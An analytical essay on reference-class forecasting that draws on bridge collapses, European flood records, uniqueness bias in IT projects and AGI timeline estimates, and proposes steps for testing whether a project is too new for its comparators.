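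In 1846 an inspector approved a railway bridge over the River Dee, the longest yet of a type that used cast-iron beams. Petroski (American Scientist, 2004) quotes a historian's account that the inspector disliked the type but approved the bridge because so many others seemed to be working. It collapsed the next year. The inspector had taken an outside view, but the bridges in the reference class were all shorter.

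This kind of failure comes late, after a long run of successes, whereas new rockets are most dangerous on their first flights. Petroski told Discover magazine that engineers take great care over daring new structures and less over those they consider standard.

Warnings usually preceded these failures. Before the Tacoma Narrows Bridge collapsed, wind had already moved several new suspension bridges, including the Golden Gate. Those bridges had shown a problem without failing, as had the Shuttle's foam and O-rings on earlier flights.

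Sibly and Walker's evidence comes from bridges that fell, so it shows how enlarged designs fail but not how often. Cable-stayed bridges, whose decks hang from towers by straight cables, show that going beyond tested sizes does not always end in disaster, especially if someone acts on the warnings. Their inventors meant them for spans of up to 1,200 feet, but by the 1990s engineers were building spans of almost 3,000 feet. Many of the cables shook alarmingly in wind and rain, so engineers fitted dampers to absorb the movement. By 2004, no completed bridge of this type had suffered a catastrophic collapse.

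### Do major bridges fail every 30 years?

Sibly and Walker also noticed that the collapses came 28 to 33 years apart. The Dee Bridge fell in 1847, the Tay Bridge in Scotland in 1879, the Quebec Bridge in 1907 and Tacoma in 1940. Two bridges made of hollow steel boxes, at Milford Haven in Wales and in Melbourne, collapsed during construction in 1970. One suggested explanation is that 30 years is about one professional generation, long enough for engineers to forget the limits of the methods they inherited. Sibly and Walker offered the timing only as "a point for discussion".

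These were not the only major failures. Bridge Owners' Forum's *Bridge Collapse Database* lists 360 collapses, and a suspension bridge at Niagara fell in 1889, in the middle of one of the gaps. If these had been the only ones, and had struck at random once every 31 years on average, the chance of four successive gaps all falling between 28 and 33 years would have been about 1 in 75,000. But if collapses worth including happened at random once every three years on average, someone who started from 1847 and looked for another collapse 28 to 33 years later, and then another, would find four in a row 43% of the time. Nobody need have chosen the dates deliberately, since people remember and repeat the cases that fit.

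The Tay Bridge does not fit the explanation very well, because, as Petroski notes, none of its spans was longer than those engineers of the time were used to. Its designer had assumed a wind force barely one-fifth of what the bridge might have faced, and the president of the inquiry called it badly designed, badly built and badly maintained.

The pattern's predictions are a better test of it. In 1993 Petroski used it to forecast a major failure around 2000, probably of a cable-stayed bridge, but none collapsed. He later proposed that two new footbridges had fulfilled the prediction, the Passerelle Solferino in Paris (1999) and the Millennium Bridge in London (2000). Both swayed so much under crowds that the authorities closed them within days, but neither fell. After a road bridge collapsed in Minneapolis in 2007, he said in Discover's *The Man Who Predicted the Bridge Collapse. Kind Of*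 that the date "might still be in the range". According to Brady, Petroski later excluded that collapse because its cause was undersized steel plates, not a new type of behaviour.

A prediction is almost impossible to refute if people can change the type of bridge, the date and whether the bridge has to fall. The pattern implies that the next failure is due around 2030, but it is not a good reason to expect one then.

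The footbridges are much better evidence for the mechanism than for the timing. Walkers push slightly sideways as well as down, and designers had ignored the sideways push because it had never mattered. On these long, light bridges, a slight sway made people fall into step to keep their balance, which increased the sway. Engineers had tested the Paris bridge with 150 people dancing to a beat, but it still swayed on opening day. Crowds had also made the Auckland Harbour Bridge sway in 1975 and the Golden Gate Bridge in 1987, but footbridge designers generally dismissed these cases as oddities.

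### Familiar values in an unfamiliar combination

According to Brady, Tacoma's deck was about as shallow for its span as the George Washington Bridge's in New York, although Structure magazine describes Tacoma's as far shallower than any earlier bridge's. The George Washington Bridge's deck weighed 31,000 pounds per foot, and Tacoma's weighed less than 6,000. If Brady is right, engineers had experience with a deck that shallow and with decks that light, but not with a long bridge whose deck was both.

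The political scientists King and Zeng (2007), in *When Can History Be Our Guide?*, offer a way to detect such combinations. They treat each past case as a point whose coordinates are its measured features. The convex hull is the smallest region without dents or holes that contains all the points. With two features, it is the shape a rubber band would make if stretched around them. A new case x lies inside the hull if it is a weighted average of the past cases x₁ to xₙ:

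x = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

where no weight is negative and the weights add up to 1. If no such weights exist, a forecast for the new case is an extrapolation.

Take three imaginary bridges and two proposed ones:

| Bridge | Span divided by deck depth | Deck weight (thousand pounds per foot) |
|---|---|---|
| Past bridge A | 100 | 5 |
| Past bridge B | 100 | 30 |
| Past bridge C | 300 | 30 |
| Proposal 1 | 200 | 20 |
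| Proposal 2 | 250 | 10 |

Proposal 1 is inside the hull, because it equals 40% of A, 10% of B and 50% of C. Proposal 2 is outside it. Checking each feature separately would miss this, because its depth ratio of 250 is between 100 and 300 and its deck weight of 10 thousand pounds per foot is between 5 and 30. But an average of the three bridges has a ratio of 250 only if C makes up 75% of it. Even if A, the lightest bridge, makes up the rest, the average deck weighs 23.75 thousand pounds per foot, which is too heavy to match Proposal 2.

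The test uses only the features of the cases, not their outcomes, so a forecaster can apply it before choosing a model. Outside the hull, two models that fit the past equally well can give very different answers, and there is no way to tell from the data which is right. *The Dangers of Extreme Counterfactuals*, the technical companion to King and Zeng's article, proves that the farther a case is from the data, the more conclusions about it depend on the choice of model. A forecast outside the hull may still be correct, but only if the model is correct there too. Astronomers, for example, can predict eclipses centuries ahead because they have good independent reasons to trust their model.

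With many features, almost every new case is outside the hull. Yes-or-no features, such as whether a project uses a new contractor, show this most clearly. A set of answers is never an average of different sets, so a new project is inside the hull only if some past project had exactly the same answers. Ten questions have 1,024 possible sets of answers, and twenty have more than a million.

Features measured on a continuous scale cause the same problem. Suppose a forecaster has 20 past projects, the usual minimum for a reference class, scattered symmetrically around a new project that is perfectly average. By Wendel's theorem, the chance that the new project is outside their hull is 1% with five features, 50% with ten and 99% with fifteen. The chance is even higher for less typical projects. A forecaster can therefore make any project look unprecedented by listing enough details, and a promoter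 can do the same to argue that past overruns are irrelevant.

Leaving out a relevant feature causes the opposite error, making a new project look more like past ones than it is. A footbridge could be inside the hull for length, width and weight and still sway because it moves sideways more easily than earlier bridges, a feature nobody had recorded. The test is only useful with a short list of features that affect the outcome, and choosing them takes some understanding of how the project could fail.

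### Floods with precedents elsewhere

In July 2021, floods in Germany and neighbouring countries killed almost 200 people and caused more than $40 billion of damage. Some rivers carried up to four times as much water as in any earlier recorded flood in the region. People there had good reason to think the floods were unprecedented.

It did have precedents, in other countries. Bertola, Blöschl and colleagues (2023), in *Megafloods in Europe can be anticipated from observations in hydrologically similar catchments*, collected the largest flow of each year at 8,023 measuring stations across Europe. They identified 510 floods since 2000 that were extreme for their river and broke the local record by a surprising margin. For each, they checked whether earlier floods elsewhere could have warned of it:

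1. Find river basins in the same climate region with a similar area, a similar average yearly flood and similar variation from year to year.
2. Take their largest floods up to the year before the one in question, measured as flow per square kilometre.
3. Draw a curve just above all of these floods. It falls as basins get larger, because a storm rarely covers the whole of a large basin at full strength.
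4. Read off the curve's value for the basin in question, and compare it with the flood that happened.

In 95.5% of cases, the flood was below the curve. The 2021 flood on the Ahr, a tributary of the Rhine, peaked at 0.80 cubic metres per second per square kilometre. The curve, based on 590 similar basins, allowed for 1.57. The floods that most influenced the curve were on rivers in Romania, Bulgaria, Serbia, Poland, France, Switzerland and other parts of Germany.

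A larger reference class helps because it is more likely to already include an extreme case. A river with 51 years of records, the average in this study, has a 1 in 52 chance of setting a new record next year if all the years are exchangeable. If 590 similar basins each have 51 years of records, and all those years are exchangeable across basins, the chance that a given river will exceed every recorded flood in the group next year is about 1 in 30,000.

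The 95.5% is not very impressive, because a curve set above the worst of several hundred basins is bound to be high. At least 85% of the floods were less than three-quarters of the curve's limit, though about 23 exceeded it. The curve gives a plausible worst case but no probability. Bertola and colleagues say it is too high for designing most flood defences, but recommend it for planning evacuations and checking the safety of very large dams.

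Still, the Ahr was an ordinary basin by the measures that Bertola and colleagues used. Its record was too short to include a flood like that of 2021. A wider class of basins contained the missing information, so abandoning precedent would have been the wrong response. Using data from other basins works because rain, soil and slopes produce extreme floods in much the same way in each. Bertola and colleagues checked this by comparing the time of year when the largest floods occurred, and found that it generally matched.

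Tacoma's designers could have used a wider reference class too. Four months after the collapse, the engineer J. K. Finch published a history of more than a century of suspension bridge failures and argued that engineers had "simply" forgotten an old problem. Wind had been destroying suspension bridges since at least 1818, but there had been no major failure between 1889 and Tacoma. The older bridges were too small to show how a 2,800-foot span would behave, but they showed that wind could bring down a light, flexible deck.

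## How to test whether a project is too new for its comparators

The engineers at Tacoma and the people living along the Ahr had useful precedents but did not look for them. Project managers often make the same mistake because they think their project is one of a kind. Flyvbjerg (2021), in *Top-Ten Behavioral Biases in Project Management*, calls this uniqueness bias, the tendency to see a project as more singular than it is. The profession encourages this bias. The Project Management Institute, its largest professional body, defines a project as an effort to create a "unique product, service, or result".

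Anyone who says a project is too new for its comparators may therefore just be showing this bias. A useful test has to separate projects that are new from those that only seem new to the people running them.

### Managers who call their projects unique

*Uniqueness Bias* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2024) studied whether projects turn out worse when their managers see them as unique. The researchers contacted 365 organisations, and 34 supplied estimated and actual results for 1,365 finished IT projects. They then interviewed the leaders of 219 of the most recent projects. Each leader rated from 1 to 10 how far they agreed that the project was unique and therefore hard to compare with others.

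Data on cost overruns were available for 167 of these projects. Each extra point on the scale was associated with an overrun 4.9 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 8.7). On the fitted line, a project scoring 1 finishes 6% under budget and one scoring 10 finishes 38% over. Flyvbjerg and colleagues put the risk of an extreme overrun, of 76% or more, at 1% for a score of 1 and 37% for a score of 10, although their published coefficients give about 30% for a score of 10.

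The ratings had no clear relationship with delays or missed benefits. The correlation with delays was only 0.05 across 108 projects. The researchers had figures on benefits for only 38 projects, so they could easily have missed an effect there.

They also checked whether the projects really were unique. For each of the 59 projects with a score of 7 or more, they searched their database for one of similar scope that had started earlier or at the same time, and found one every time. Of the 23 projects with scores of 9 or 10, 18 were replacements of old computer systems. One manager at a logistics company described the installation of a standard warehouse package in the Czech Republic as absolutely unique, although the company already ran the same package at nearly 1,000 other sites.

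### Bias or real newness?

Flyvbjerg and colleagues conclude that the belief itself harms projects, because managers who think their project is unique don't learn from others. But the leaders gave their ratings after the projects had finished, and a manager whose budget has tripled has a good reason to say that nothing could have prepared the team for it. The researchers accept that they can't rule this out statistically.

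Real newness could also cause both the high uniqueness ratings and the overruns. Leaders gave higher ratings to projects with many unknowns in the design, complex processing and shifting requirements. Flyvbjerg and colleagues treat these features as signs that a project is likely to suffer from uniqueness bias, but a project that really was hard to compare with others could be expected to have them too. In the main analysis, none of these features helped to predict extreme overruns once the model included the uniqueness rating. In an appendix model, however, unknowns in the design were separately associated with extreme overruns (p = 0.039). The researchers dropped that variable from their final model because the evidence was not strong enough.

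The check for real uniqueness is inconclusive because the researchers looked only for an earlier project of similar scope. By that standard the Tacoma Narrows Bridge was not new, since there were already plenty of suspension bridges. The study also cannot support the researchers' conclusion that perceived and actual uniqueness are uncorrelated, because they checked only the projects that scored high on perceived uniqueness and classed all of them as not unique. Without variation in actual uniqueness, the study cannot measure a correlation or show whether real newness matters.

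Even the Czech manager was partly right. Nobody in the country had worked with the software, so the manager could not hire experienced developers locally. In Merrow's data on industrial projects, technology that was new only to the company still raised the overrun by 8 points. The company's chief information officer responded sensibly by sending the manager to headquarters to meet the in-house experts and sending developers to help.

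Winch, a project management scholar whom Cantarelli and colleagues quote, argues that very large projects "are indeed relatively unique", even if their promoters sometimes make them more so than necessary. Britain's Building Cost Information Service has supplied comparisons for six decades, but Winch thinks such comparisons are rigorous only for projects that are not very unusual, so he wants a measure of how unique a project is. Flyvbjerg and colleagues suggest countering uniqueness bias by banning the word "unique". A measure is a better response because it could also expose false claims of newness.

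None of these explanations is a reason to expect a smaller overrun from a project that seems unique. Promoters usually call a project new to escape the bad record of earlier ones. On this evidence, a forecaster who accepts that a project is new should start from the overruns of earlier projects and estimate how much to add.

### Every project belongs to many classes

A project's newness is harder to measure because no single reference class is the correct one. The Edinburgh tram was a light-rail line, a rail project, a British public works project and a project run by an inexperienced company, and each of these classes has a different record. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. It is most obvious for frequentists, who define a probability as how often something happens in a class of cases. Hájek (2007) argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that other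 theories of probability have their own versions of the problem, including the theory that treats probabilities as degrees of belief.

Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale*, use a rodeo to illustrate the problem. Of the 1,000 people who attended, only ten paid. The crowd included ten boy scouts, nine of whom paid, and three Canadians, two of whom paid. Alfred was the only Canadian scout there. The chance that he didn't pay is 99% if we treat him as a spectator, 10% if we treat him as a scout and 33% if we treat him as a Canadian.

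Nine scouts and two Canadians paid, but only ten people paid in total, so at least one of them must have been both a scout and a Canadian, and that can only be Alfred. Forecasters rarely have information that settles a question so clearly.

Roth and Tolbert show that the problem shrinks when someone makes many predictions. Suppose one model gives a group of road schemes a 20% chance of a large overrun and another gives the same schemes 50%. Once a few hundred schemes have finished, at least one model will be clearly wrong, and the forecaster can correct it. A transport ministry can therefore learn which reference classes work, but the builders of the first fusion power plant can't, because they have only one plant to forecast.

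People can also abuse the freedom to choose a reference class by grouping things that have little in common. *The Outside View's Domain*, a post on the forum LessWrong, parodies this in an imaginary dialogue. Plato argues that waking comes from sleeping, so life must come from death. When his companion objects that these are different things, Plato accuses him of taking the inside view to avoid an unwelcome conclusion. Sometimes the differences between cases are what matter most, and a rule against mentioning them would shield any bad analogy from criticism.

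The six steps below let a forecaster check whether a proposed reference class is clearly wrong for the project, though no procedure can identify the one right class. The steps use ordinary statistical checks and the evidence on new technology. Nobody has tested them as a complete procedure.

### Step 1: split the project into parts and outcomes

A project without close precedents usually has parts that have been built many times before. A fusion plant needs a turbine hall, a cooling system and a grid connection, as other power plants do. *The uniqueness trap* (2025), a magazine article, recommends breaking a project into components when no comparable project exists. A project leader at an international bank told Flyvbjerg and colleagues that this worked for IT programmes that had seemed unique. The bank's teams asked colleagues who had moved systems before how to plan a move, and asked other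 project teams how long it took to set up a test environment.

A reference class can be a good guide to one outcome and a poor guide to another, so a forecaster should also run the remaining steps separately for cost, time, performance and safety. In RAND's study of chemical plants, for example, the share of money spent on new technology best predicted cost, but the number of new process steps best predicted output.

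Splitting a project into parts can also hide its newness. During the Apollo programme, NASA's leaders complained about people who saw it as "so special", and said that the basic knowledge and technology for a moon landing already existed. That may have been true of the parts, but nobody had made them work together on a flight to the moon. Merrow's later data showed that joining proven steps for the first time raises costs, so the list of parts should include the connections between them. Even if the connections cause no trouble, six parts that each have a 95% chance of working have only a 74% chance of all working, assuming they fail independently.

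### Step 2: score newness by features fixed in advance

The forecaster next writes down a few features that could plausibly change the outcome. For an industrial plant, these might be the share of the cost spent on unproven technology, the number of new steps, the plant's size compared with the largest earlier one, and whether the operators have run anything similar. RAND's newness scores are a good model because they rely on counts and percentages more than on impressions.

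The list has to come before the forecast, so that nobody can add or drop features to get the answer they want. Somebody who does not stand to gain from the project should score it, and should also score the past projects using documents from before they began, so that knowing the results does not influence the scores. The ratings in the uniqueness study fail this requirement, as do RAND's ratings of impurity problems.

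It is better to match past projects to the new one on a short list of properties than on a long one. Cantarelli and colleagues describe a study of 52 projects in which forecasts became more accurate as the past projects shared more properties with the new one. But each added property left fewer past projects to use, which made the results less reliable.

### Step 3: check the range of the class

The forecaster then compares the new project's scores with those of the class, first one feature at a time and then all features together. For the combined comparison, the forecaster uses the convex hull test, which can detect a project that combines ordinary values in a way no past project did.

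A project outside the range of its class needs a closer look, but not always a higher forecast. It may be outside the range because its team has more experience than any in the class, for example. A project inside the range can also lack similar comparators. If a class contains ten small tramways and ten enormous railways, a medium-sized line is inside the range of sizes, but nothing in the class is close to its size. Its forecast therefore depends on the assumption that costs change smoothly between the two groups.

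### Step 4: forecast the newest members from the older ones

Most reference classes contain some projects that were very new when they began, such as the first plant of a design. A forecaster can use these to test how well the class predicts new projects, by forecasting each one using only projects that had finished before it started. If the method works for new projects, about one in five should exceed their P80 forecasts.

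Here is an illustration with invented numbers. A forecaster sets aside ten first attempts and finds that six exceeded their P80. If the forecasts were sound and the projects independent, the chance of six or more would be

P(X ≥ 6) = Σ C(10, j) × 0.2^j × 0.8^(10−j), for j from 6 to 10

where C(10, j) is the number of ways to choose j projects out of ten. The answer is 0.6%, so the forecaster should conclude that the older projects are too optimistic a guide to first attempts. (This is the chance of such a result if the forecasts are sound, not the chance that they are sound.)

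The early rockets that Benjamin and colleagues counted would fail a rough version of this test. Five of the 19 first launches failed. At the overall failure rate of 6.8%, the chance of five or more failures would be about 0.8%.

The 0.6% figure depends on the P80 being exactly right for the older projects. Suppose the forecaster estimated it from 19 of them, by taking the sixteenth-smallest overrun, and used it for all ten first attempts. The chance of six or more exceeding it is then 2.2%, even if the old and new projects are exchangeable, because an estimate that happens to be too low is too low for all ten. The overruns may also share a cause. If a jump in steel prices hit all ten projects at once, six overshoots would be much weaker evidence than six with separate causes.

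A small sample can easily miss a real problem. The table assumes an exact P80 and independent projects. Its threshold is the smallest number of overshoots that keeps the chance of a false alarm below 5%.

| First attempts set aside | Overshoots that raise the alarm | Chance of a false alarm | Chance of detecting a true overshoot rate of 40% | Chance of detecting a true overshoot rate of 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
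| 5 | 4 | 0.7% | 9% | 34% |
| 10 | 5 | 3.3% | 37% | 83% |
| 30 | 11 | 2.6% | 71% | Over 99% |

With five first attempts, the test would usually miss a class whose projects overshoot their P80 three times as often as they should, so a pass means very little. With ten, it would still miss a doubled overshoot rate almost two-thirds of the time. A larger sample would help, but few fields have 30 first attempts with good records.

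The forecaster can detect more problems by accepting more false alarms. Lowering the alarm threshold to four overshoots out of ten increases the chance of detecting a 40% overshoot rate from 37% to 62%, but also increases the chance of a false alarm from 3% to 12%. The lower threshold is worth using if a false alarm only means holding a larger reserve and a missed problem could bankrupt the funder, but not if the alarm would stop a useful project.

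Repeating the test makes false alarms more likely. Someone who applies the ten-project version to five independent outcomes has a 15% chance of at least one, so it is important to report the tests that found nothing.

### Step 5: remove the worst case and redraw the class

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that ten past projects overran by 5%, 10%, 10%, 15%, 20%, 25%, 30%, 40%, 60% and 285%. The average overrun is 50%, or 24% without the worst project. The P80 is 40% either way. A funder could reasonably use this class to set a P80 budget, but should not rely on it to estimate the average overrun, which depends mostly on one project.

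If removing the worst case changes little, the test is less informative, because the tail may be thin or the class may not yet contain a really bad project.

Redrawing the reference class tests how much the result depends on the forecaster's choice of class. If every defensible class leads to the same decision, the forecaster doesn't need to settle which one is right. In Edinburgh, the choice of category determined whether the tram's funding looked sufficient, so the planners should have reported the figures for both categories.

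### Step 6: watch the early results

A forecast made at the start should include ranges for things the team will learn soon, such as the first bids, the results of a pilot plant or the hours spent on the first drawings. An early result outside its range is evidence that the project does not belong to its reference class.

Suppose the earlier steps leave a 20% chance that the class is wrong. The first large contract then costs more than its P95, which happens 5% of the time if the class is right and, say, 40% of the time if it is wrong. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the class is wrong is now

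(0.2 × 0.4) / (0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.05) = 67%

The answer depends on the 40%, which is a guess. Writing down such guesses beforehand at least makes it harder for a team to explain away bad news later.

The American fusion experiment NCSX shows why the early results should come from the newest parts. Outside experts validated its cost estimates before anyone had tried to manufacture prototypes. *Reference Class Forecasting and its application to Fusion power plant cost estimates* (Brown, Lux and Cowan, 2023) reports that the team massively underestimated how much rework the parts would need to meet the design's quality requirements, and that the project was cancelled. Progress on an ordinary building would not have revealed this problem.

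### Borrowing first attempts from other fields

If a class fails these tests, the forecaster can replace it with a class of projects that were similarly new, even if from other fields. Brown, Lux and Cowan did this for STEP, a British programme to build a prototype fusion power plant. The programme commissioned a reference class of more than 250 projects from around the world, worth over $600 billion in total. The resulting forecasts are confidential.

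As a check, Brown and colleagues collected a much smaller set of public cases of similar scale, complexity and novelty. They report an uplift of 118% for this set and suggest that fusion projects might need to add more than 100% to their initial estimates. They acknowledge that the set is smaller than the usual minimum of 20 to 30 projects.

The 118% may also be a mistake. The same paper says that the cost of Crossrail, a London railway, increased by 128% when it rose from £14.8 billion to £18.9 billion. The increase was 28%, and 128% is the final cost as a percentage of the estimate. The paper makes the same error with the High Speed 2 railway, calling a rise from £48 billion to £125 billion an overrun of 260% instead of 160%. If the 118% has the same error, the right uplift is 18%. Anyone planning to use the figure should first recalculate it from the original costs.

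Nobody can validate the fusion forecast directly until someone finishes a fusion plant. Nawal, Lux and colleagues (2024) warn in *Fusion Power Plant Cost Modeling Uncertainties* that early cost estimates based on comparisons with existing technologies are highly uncertain. The forecaster could still run a partial test by leaving out all the first attempts from one field, such as spaceflight, and checking whether the other fields' first attempts would have predicted them. If they would not, there is little reason to expect them to predict fusion.

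A less similar class can also provide a minimum for cost risk. About two decades ago, a Swedish official needed to know how much the nuclear industry should pay into a fund for dismantling its reactors and storing their waste. Consultants had estimated a lower cost risk than that of ordinary roads and railways. The official thought this made no sense, since builders had centuries of experience with roads and almost none with dismantling reactors. Flyvbjerg and colleagues recount that Flyvbjerg at first declined to help because the project seemed unique. The official then suggested using his transport data as a floor, and Sweden made this national policy.

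Later evidence suggests the floor was in the right direction but much too low. In the 2026 comparison of 23 project types by Flyvbjerg, Budzier and Christodoulou, the average overrun was 39% for rail and 233% for nuclear waste storage. A floor can correct an absurdly low forecast, but it doesn't show how much higher the real cost will be.

### Weighting and mixing past cases

Another correction keeps the class but gives more weight to the projects most like the new one. If past project i had an overrun of xᵢ and a similarity of wᵢ, the forecast is

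(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

Suppose 18 ordinary projects overran by 30% each and two very new ones by 120% each. The simple average is 39%. If the planned project resembles the two very new ones, and the forecaster gives those a weight of 1 and the others 0.1, the forecast rises to 77%, but it now depends heavily on two cases. The 20 weighted projects provide only about as much information as seven equally weighted ones, by the standard formula that divides the square of the sum of the weights by the sum of their squares.

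Lovallo, Clarke and Camerer (2012), in *Robust analogizing and the outside view*, tested this idea on film revenues and found that similarity-based forecasts were better than those of regression models. In a separate study of private-equity investments, they found that a whole class of analogies worked better than a few that the decision maker knew well. These results are evidence for weighting, but films and investments are common, and there are many past cases to choose from.

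Weighting cannot predict an unprecedented outcome, because a weighted average is never higher than the worst case in the class. No one has shown that it works for first-of-a-kind projects, either. Cantarelli and colleagues describe a newer version that takes its weights from data instead of expert judgement. It produced more cautious forecasts in an early study, but they note that researchers have not yet tested it widely.

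A forecaster who cannot decide between classes can mix them. If pⱼ is the probability that class j is the right one, the chance that the cost exceeds a budget b is

P(cost > b) = p₁P₁(cost > b) + p₂P₂(cost > b) + …

Suppose 5% of ordinary projects cost more than double their estimates, compared with 40% of first attempts, and the forecaster gives the ordinary class a two-thirds chance of being the right one. The mixed forecast is a 17% chance of costing more than double, whereas using only the likelier class would give 5%. Mixing stops the forecaster from ignoring a dangerous possibility because it is less likely. The forecaster has to mix the probabilities before reading off the P80, because averaging the two classes' P80s would understate the risk of large overruns.

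The evidence for mixing is mostly indirect. Cantarelli and colleagues review one study that combined a reference class forecast with one from a model of the project. The combination had a smaller error than either alone, but the researcher tested it on simulated decisions, not real projects. Cantarelli and colleagues also find that studies reporting gains from improved versions of reference class forecasting usually cover few projects or a narrow range of them. The probabilities in the mixture are also judgements, so a promoter can get a low forecast by giving the class of first attempts a very small probability.

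### Limiting the loss when no forecast is reliable

If every reference class fails and the corrected forecasts disagree by a factor of ten, the funder can limit how much depends on the forecast. A company might spend £10 million on a pilot plant before committing £500 million to the full one, and decide in advance which results would make it stop. If the pilot fails, the company loses £10 million, whatever the full plant would have cost. Sweden's nuclear fund was similar in that the government could change the industry's payments as it learned more.

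Cantarelli and colleagues suggest studying stopping rules of this kind, which are not yet a proven remedy. They also object to the common advice to "cut off the fat tail" by managing the biggest risks, because nobody knows how much a given amount of risk management should reduce the uplift. A firm spending limit avoids this problem, provided the funder really would stop.

The equivalent for safety is to test a system where a failure would do little harm, and to keep a safety margin for causes of failure that the analysis missed. Limiting exposure works only if the damage can be contained. Testing a pilot plant in an empty field limits the harm from an explosion, but a bridge eventually has to carry people, and a pilot will not reveal a danger that appears only at full size.

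## Forecasts of AI progress and where precedent misled them

Forecasters have learned from past overruns to expect projects to finish later than their builders promise. For people who have to prepare for AI, a forecast made this way is too optimistic if AI arrives sooner than predicted, because they will have less time than they expected.

### A forecast from past failures alone

Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, worked out what precedent alone implies about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at the same cost or less. Davidson imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began, and learned each year only how much effort had gone into the field and that nobody had built AGI yet.

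The starting point is Laplace's rule of succession. It treats each year as a trial with the same unknown chance of success and assumes at first that every chance from 0 to 1 is equally likely. After n failures, the chance that the next trial succeeds is 1/(n + 2). By the start of 2020 there had been 64 failed years, so the chance for the next one was 1 in 66. The chance of 16 more failures was

65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81 = 65/81 = 80%

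which leaves a 20% chance of AGI by 2036.

Davidson thought this was much too high. The rule implies that researchers in 1956 had a 50% chance of building AGI in their first year and a 91% chance in their first ten. The answer also depends on an arbitrary choice of trial length. The chance for the first decade is 83% with two-year trials and 99% with one-month trials.

A more general rule lets the forecaster choose the chance of success on the first trial. If that is 1/N, the chance on the next trial after n failures is

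1/(N + n/v)

where v, the number of "virtual successes", sets how firmly the forecaster holds the initial view. A low v makes each failure count for more. Davidson preferred a v between 0.5 and 1. If v is 1, the chance of at least one success in the next k trials is

k/(N + n + k − 1)

This is the formula for breaking a record among exchangeable projects, k/(n + k), with N − 1 imaginary failures added to the past. Laplace's rule is the case N = 2.

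To choose N, Davidson looked at four reference classes:

| Reference class | First-trial probability it suggests |
|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a serious research field set out to build | About 1 in 300, on a conservative reading |
| Technologies that such fields were trying to build in 2020 | Below 1 in 100 |
| Technologies that transformed work and society | Below 1 in 130 |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1 in 170 |

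Davidson found the first class the most relevant. Its 11 examples took a median of 75 years, but they were all successes, so the conservative assumption is only a 25% chance of success within a century. Davidson called all four arguments fairly weak and settled on 1 in 300, with a range from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100. With N at 300, the chance of AGI by 2036 is 16/379, or 4.2%.

The forecaster also has to decide what counts as a trial. It could be a year, or a fixed percentage increase in total research effort or in the computing power behind the largest AI systems. If each 1% increase in research effort is a trial, a decade in which the total doubles contains about 70 trials, and one in which it grows by a tenth contains about 10. Davidson expected both inputs to grow quickly, so counting them raised the forecast for 2036:

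| First-trial probability | Counting years | Counting research effort | Counting computing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low (1 in 1,000 for a year) | 1% | 2% | 2% |
| Central (1 in 300) | 4% | 8% | 15% |
| High (1 in 100) | 9% | 15% | 22% |

Davidson's central case gave each way of counting an initial weight of 30% and assigned the remaining 10% to AGI being impossible. In 2021, this produced a probability of AGI of about 8% by the end of 2036 and 20% by 2100. Other assumptions that Davidson found plausible gave probabilities from 1% to 18% for 2036.

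Davidson offered the 8% as a starting point for people to adjust with other evidence, not as a final prediction. The method leaves out how capable AI systems are. In 2021 Davidson listed this as a reason to think the near-term figures were too high, because the best systems were nowhere near AGI. Since then the omission has started to bias the figures downward instead. At the end of 2026, someone counting only the 71 years without AGI would put the chance of AGI in 2027 at 1 in 371, or 0.3%, whether AI systems could barely write a paragraph or were proving famous conjectures.

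### What forecasters expected in 2022

Human forecasters can use such evidence, and some of their AI forecasts now have known outcomes. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for 169 people. Some were experts on AI, climate, nuclear weapons or disease, and the others were superforecasters, people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reviews the 38 questions, out of 172, that had been settled. Four of them concerned AI's performance on tests. These are the probabilities the two groups gave to what actually happened:

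| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

AI systems reached the Olympiad gold standard in July 2025. Both groups had expected slower progress, and superforecasters were further off on every question. But the four results are far from independent evidence, because the same improvements in language models produced them all.

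The same people made the opposite mistake about climate technology. The median superforecaster expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the median expert expected 0.60 million. The machines captured 0.01 million. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity also cost far more than either group expected. These forecasters therefore underestimated progress in software but not in general, since they were too optimistic about industrial plants, as engineers usually are.

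Individual forecasters also did worse than two mechanical rules, one predicting no change and the other continuing the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts did slightly better than the no-change rule but didn't beat the trend rule. These results are less useful for forecasting AI than they sound, because the comparison covers all 38 questions, many of which were about rare events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly.

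The tournament's longest-range forecasts have not yet resolved. According to *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, the median date for advanced AI was 2060 among 32 to 34 superforecasters and 2046 among the only nine domain experts who answered.

### Forecasts about the Millennium problems

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a prize for solving each of seven famous problems. By 2025 mathematicians had solved only one. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) reports forecasts, collected in August and September 2025 from 277 experts and 58 superforecasters, of whether AI would solve or substantially help solve another. The median expert gave a 10% chance of this by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. Superforecasters gave similar figures.

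In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI proof of half of the problem on quantum Yang–Mills theory, one of the six Millennium Prize Problems then unsolved. A month later, a proof produced with AI settled another of the six, the Riemann hypothesis.

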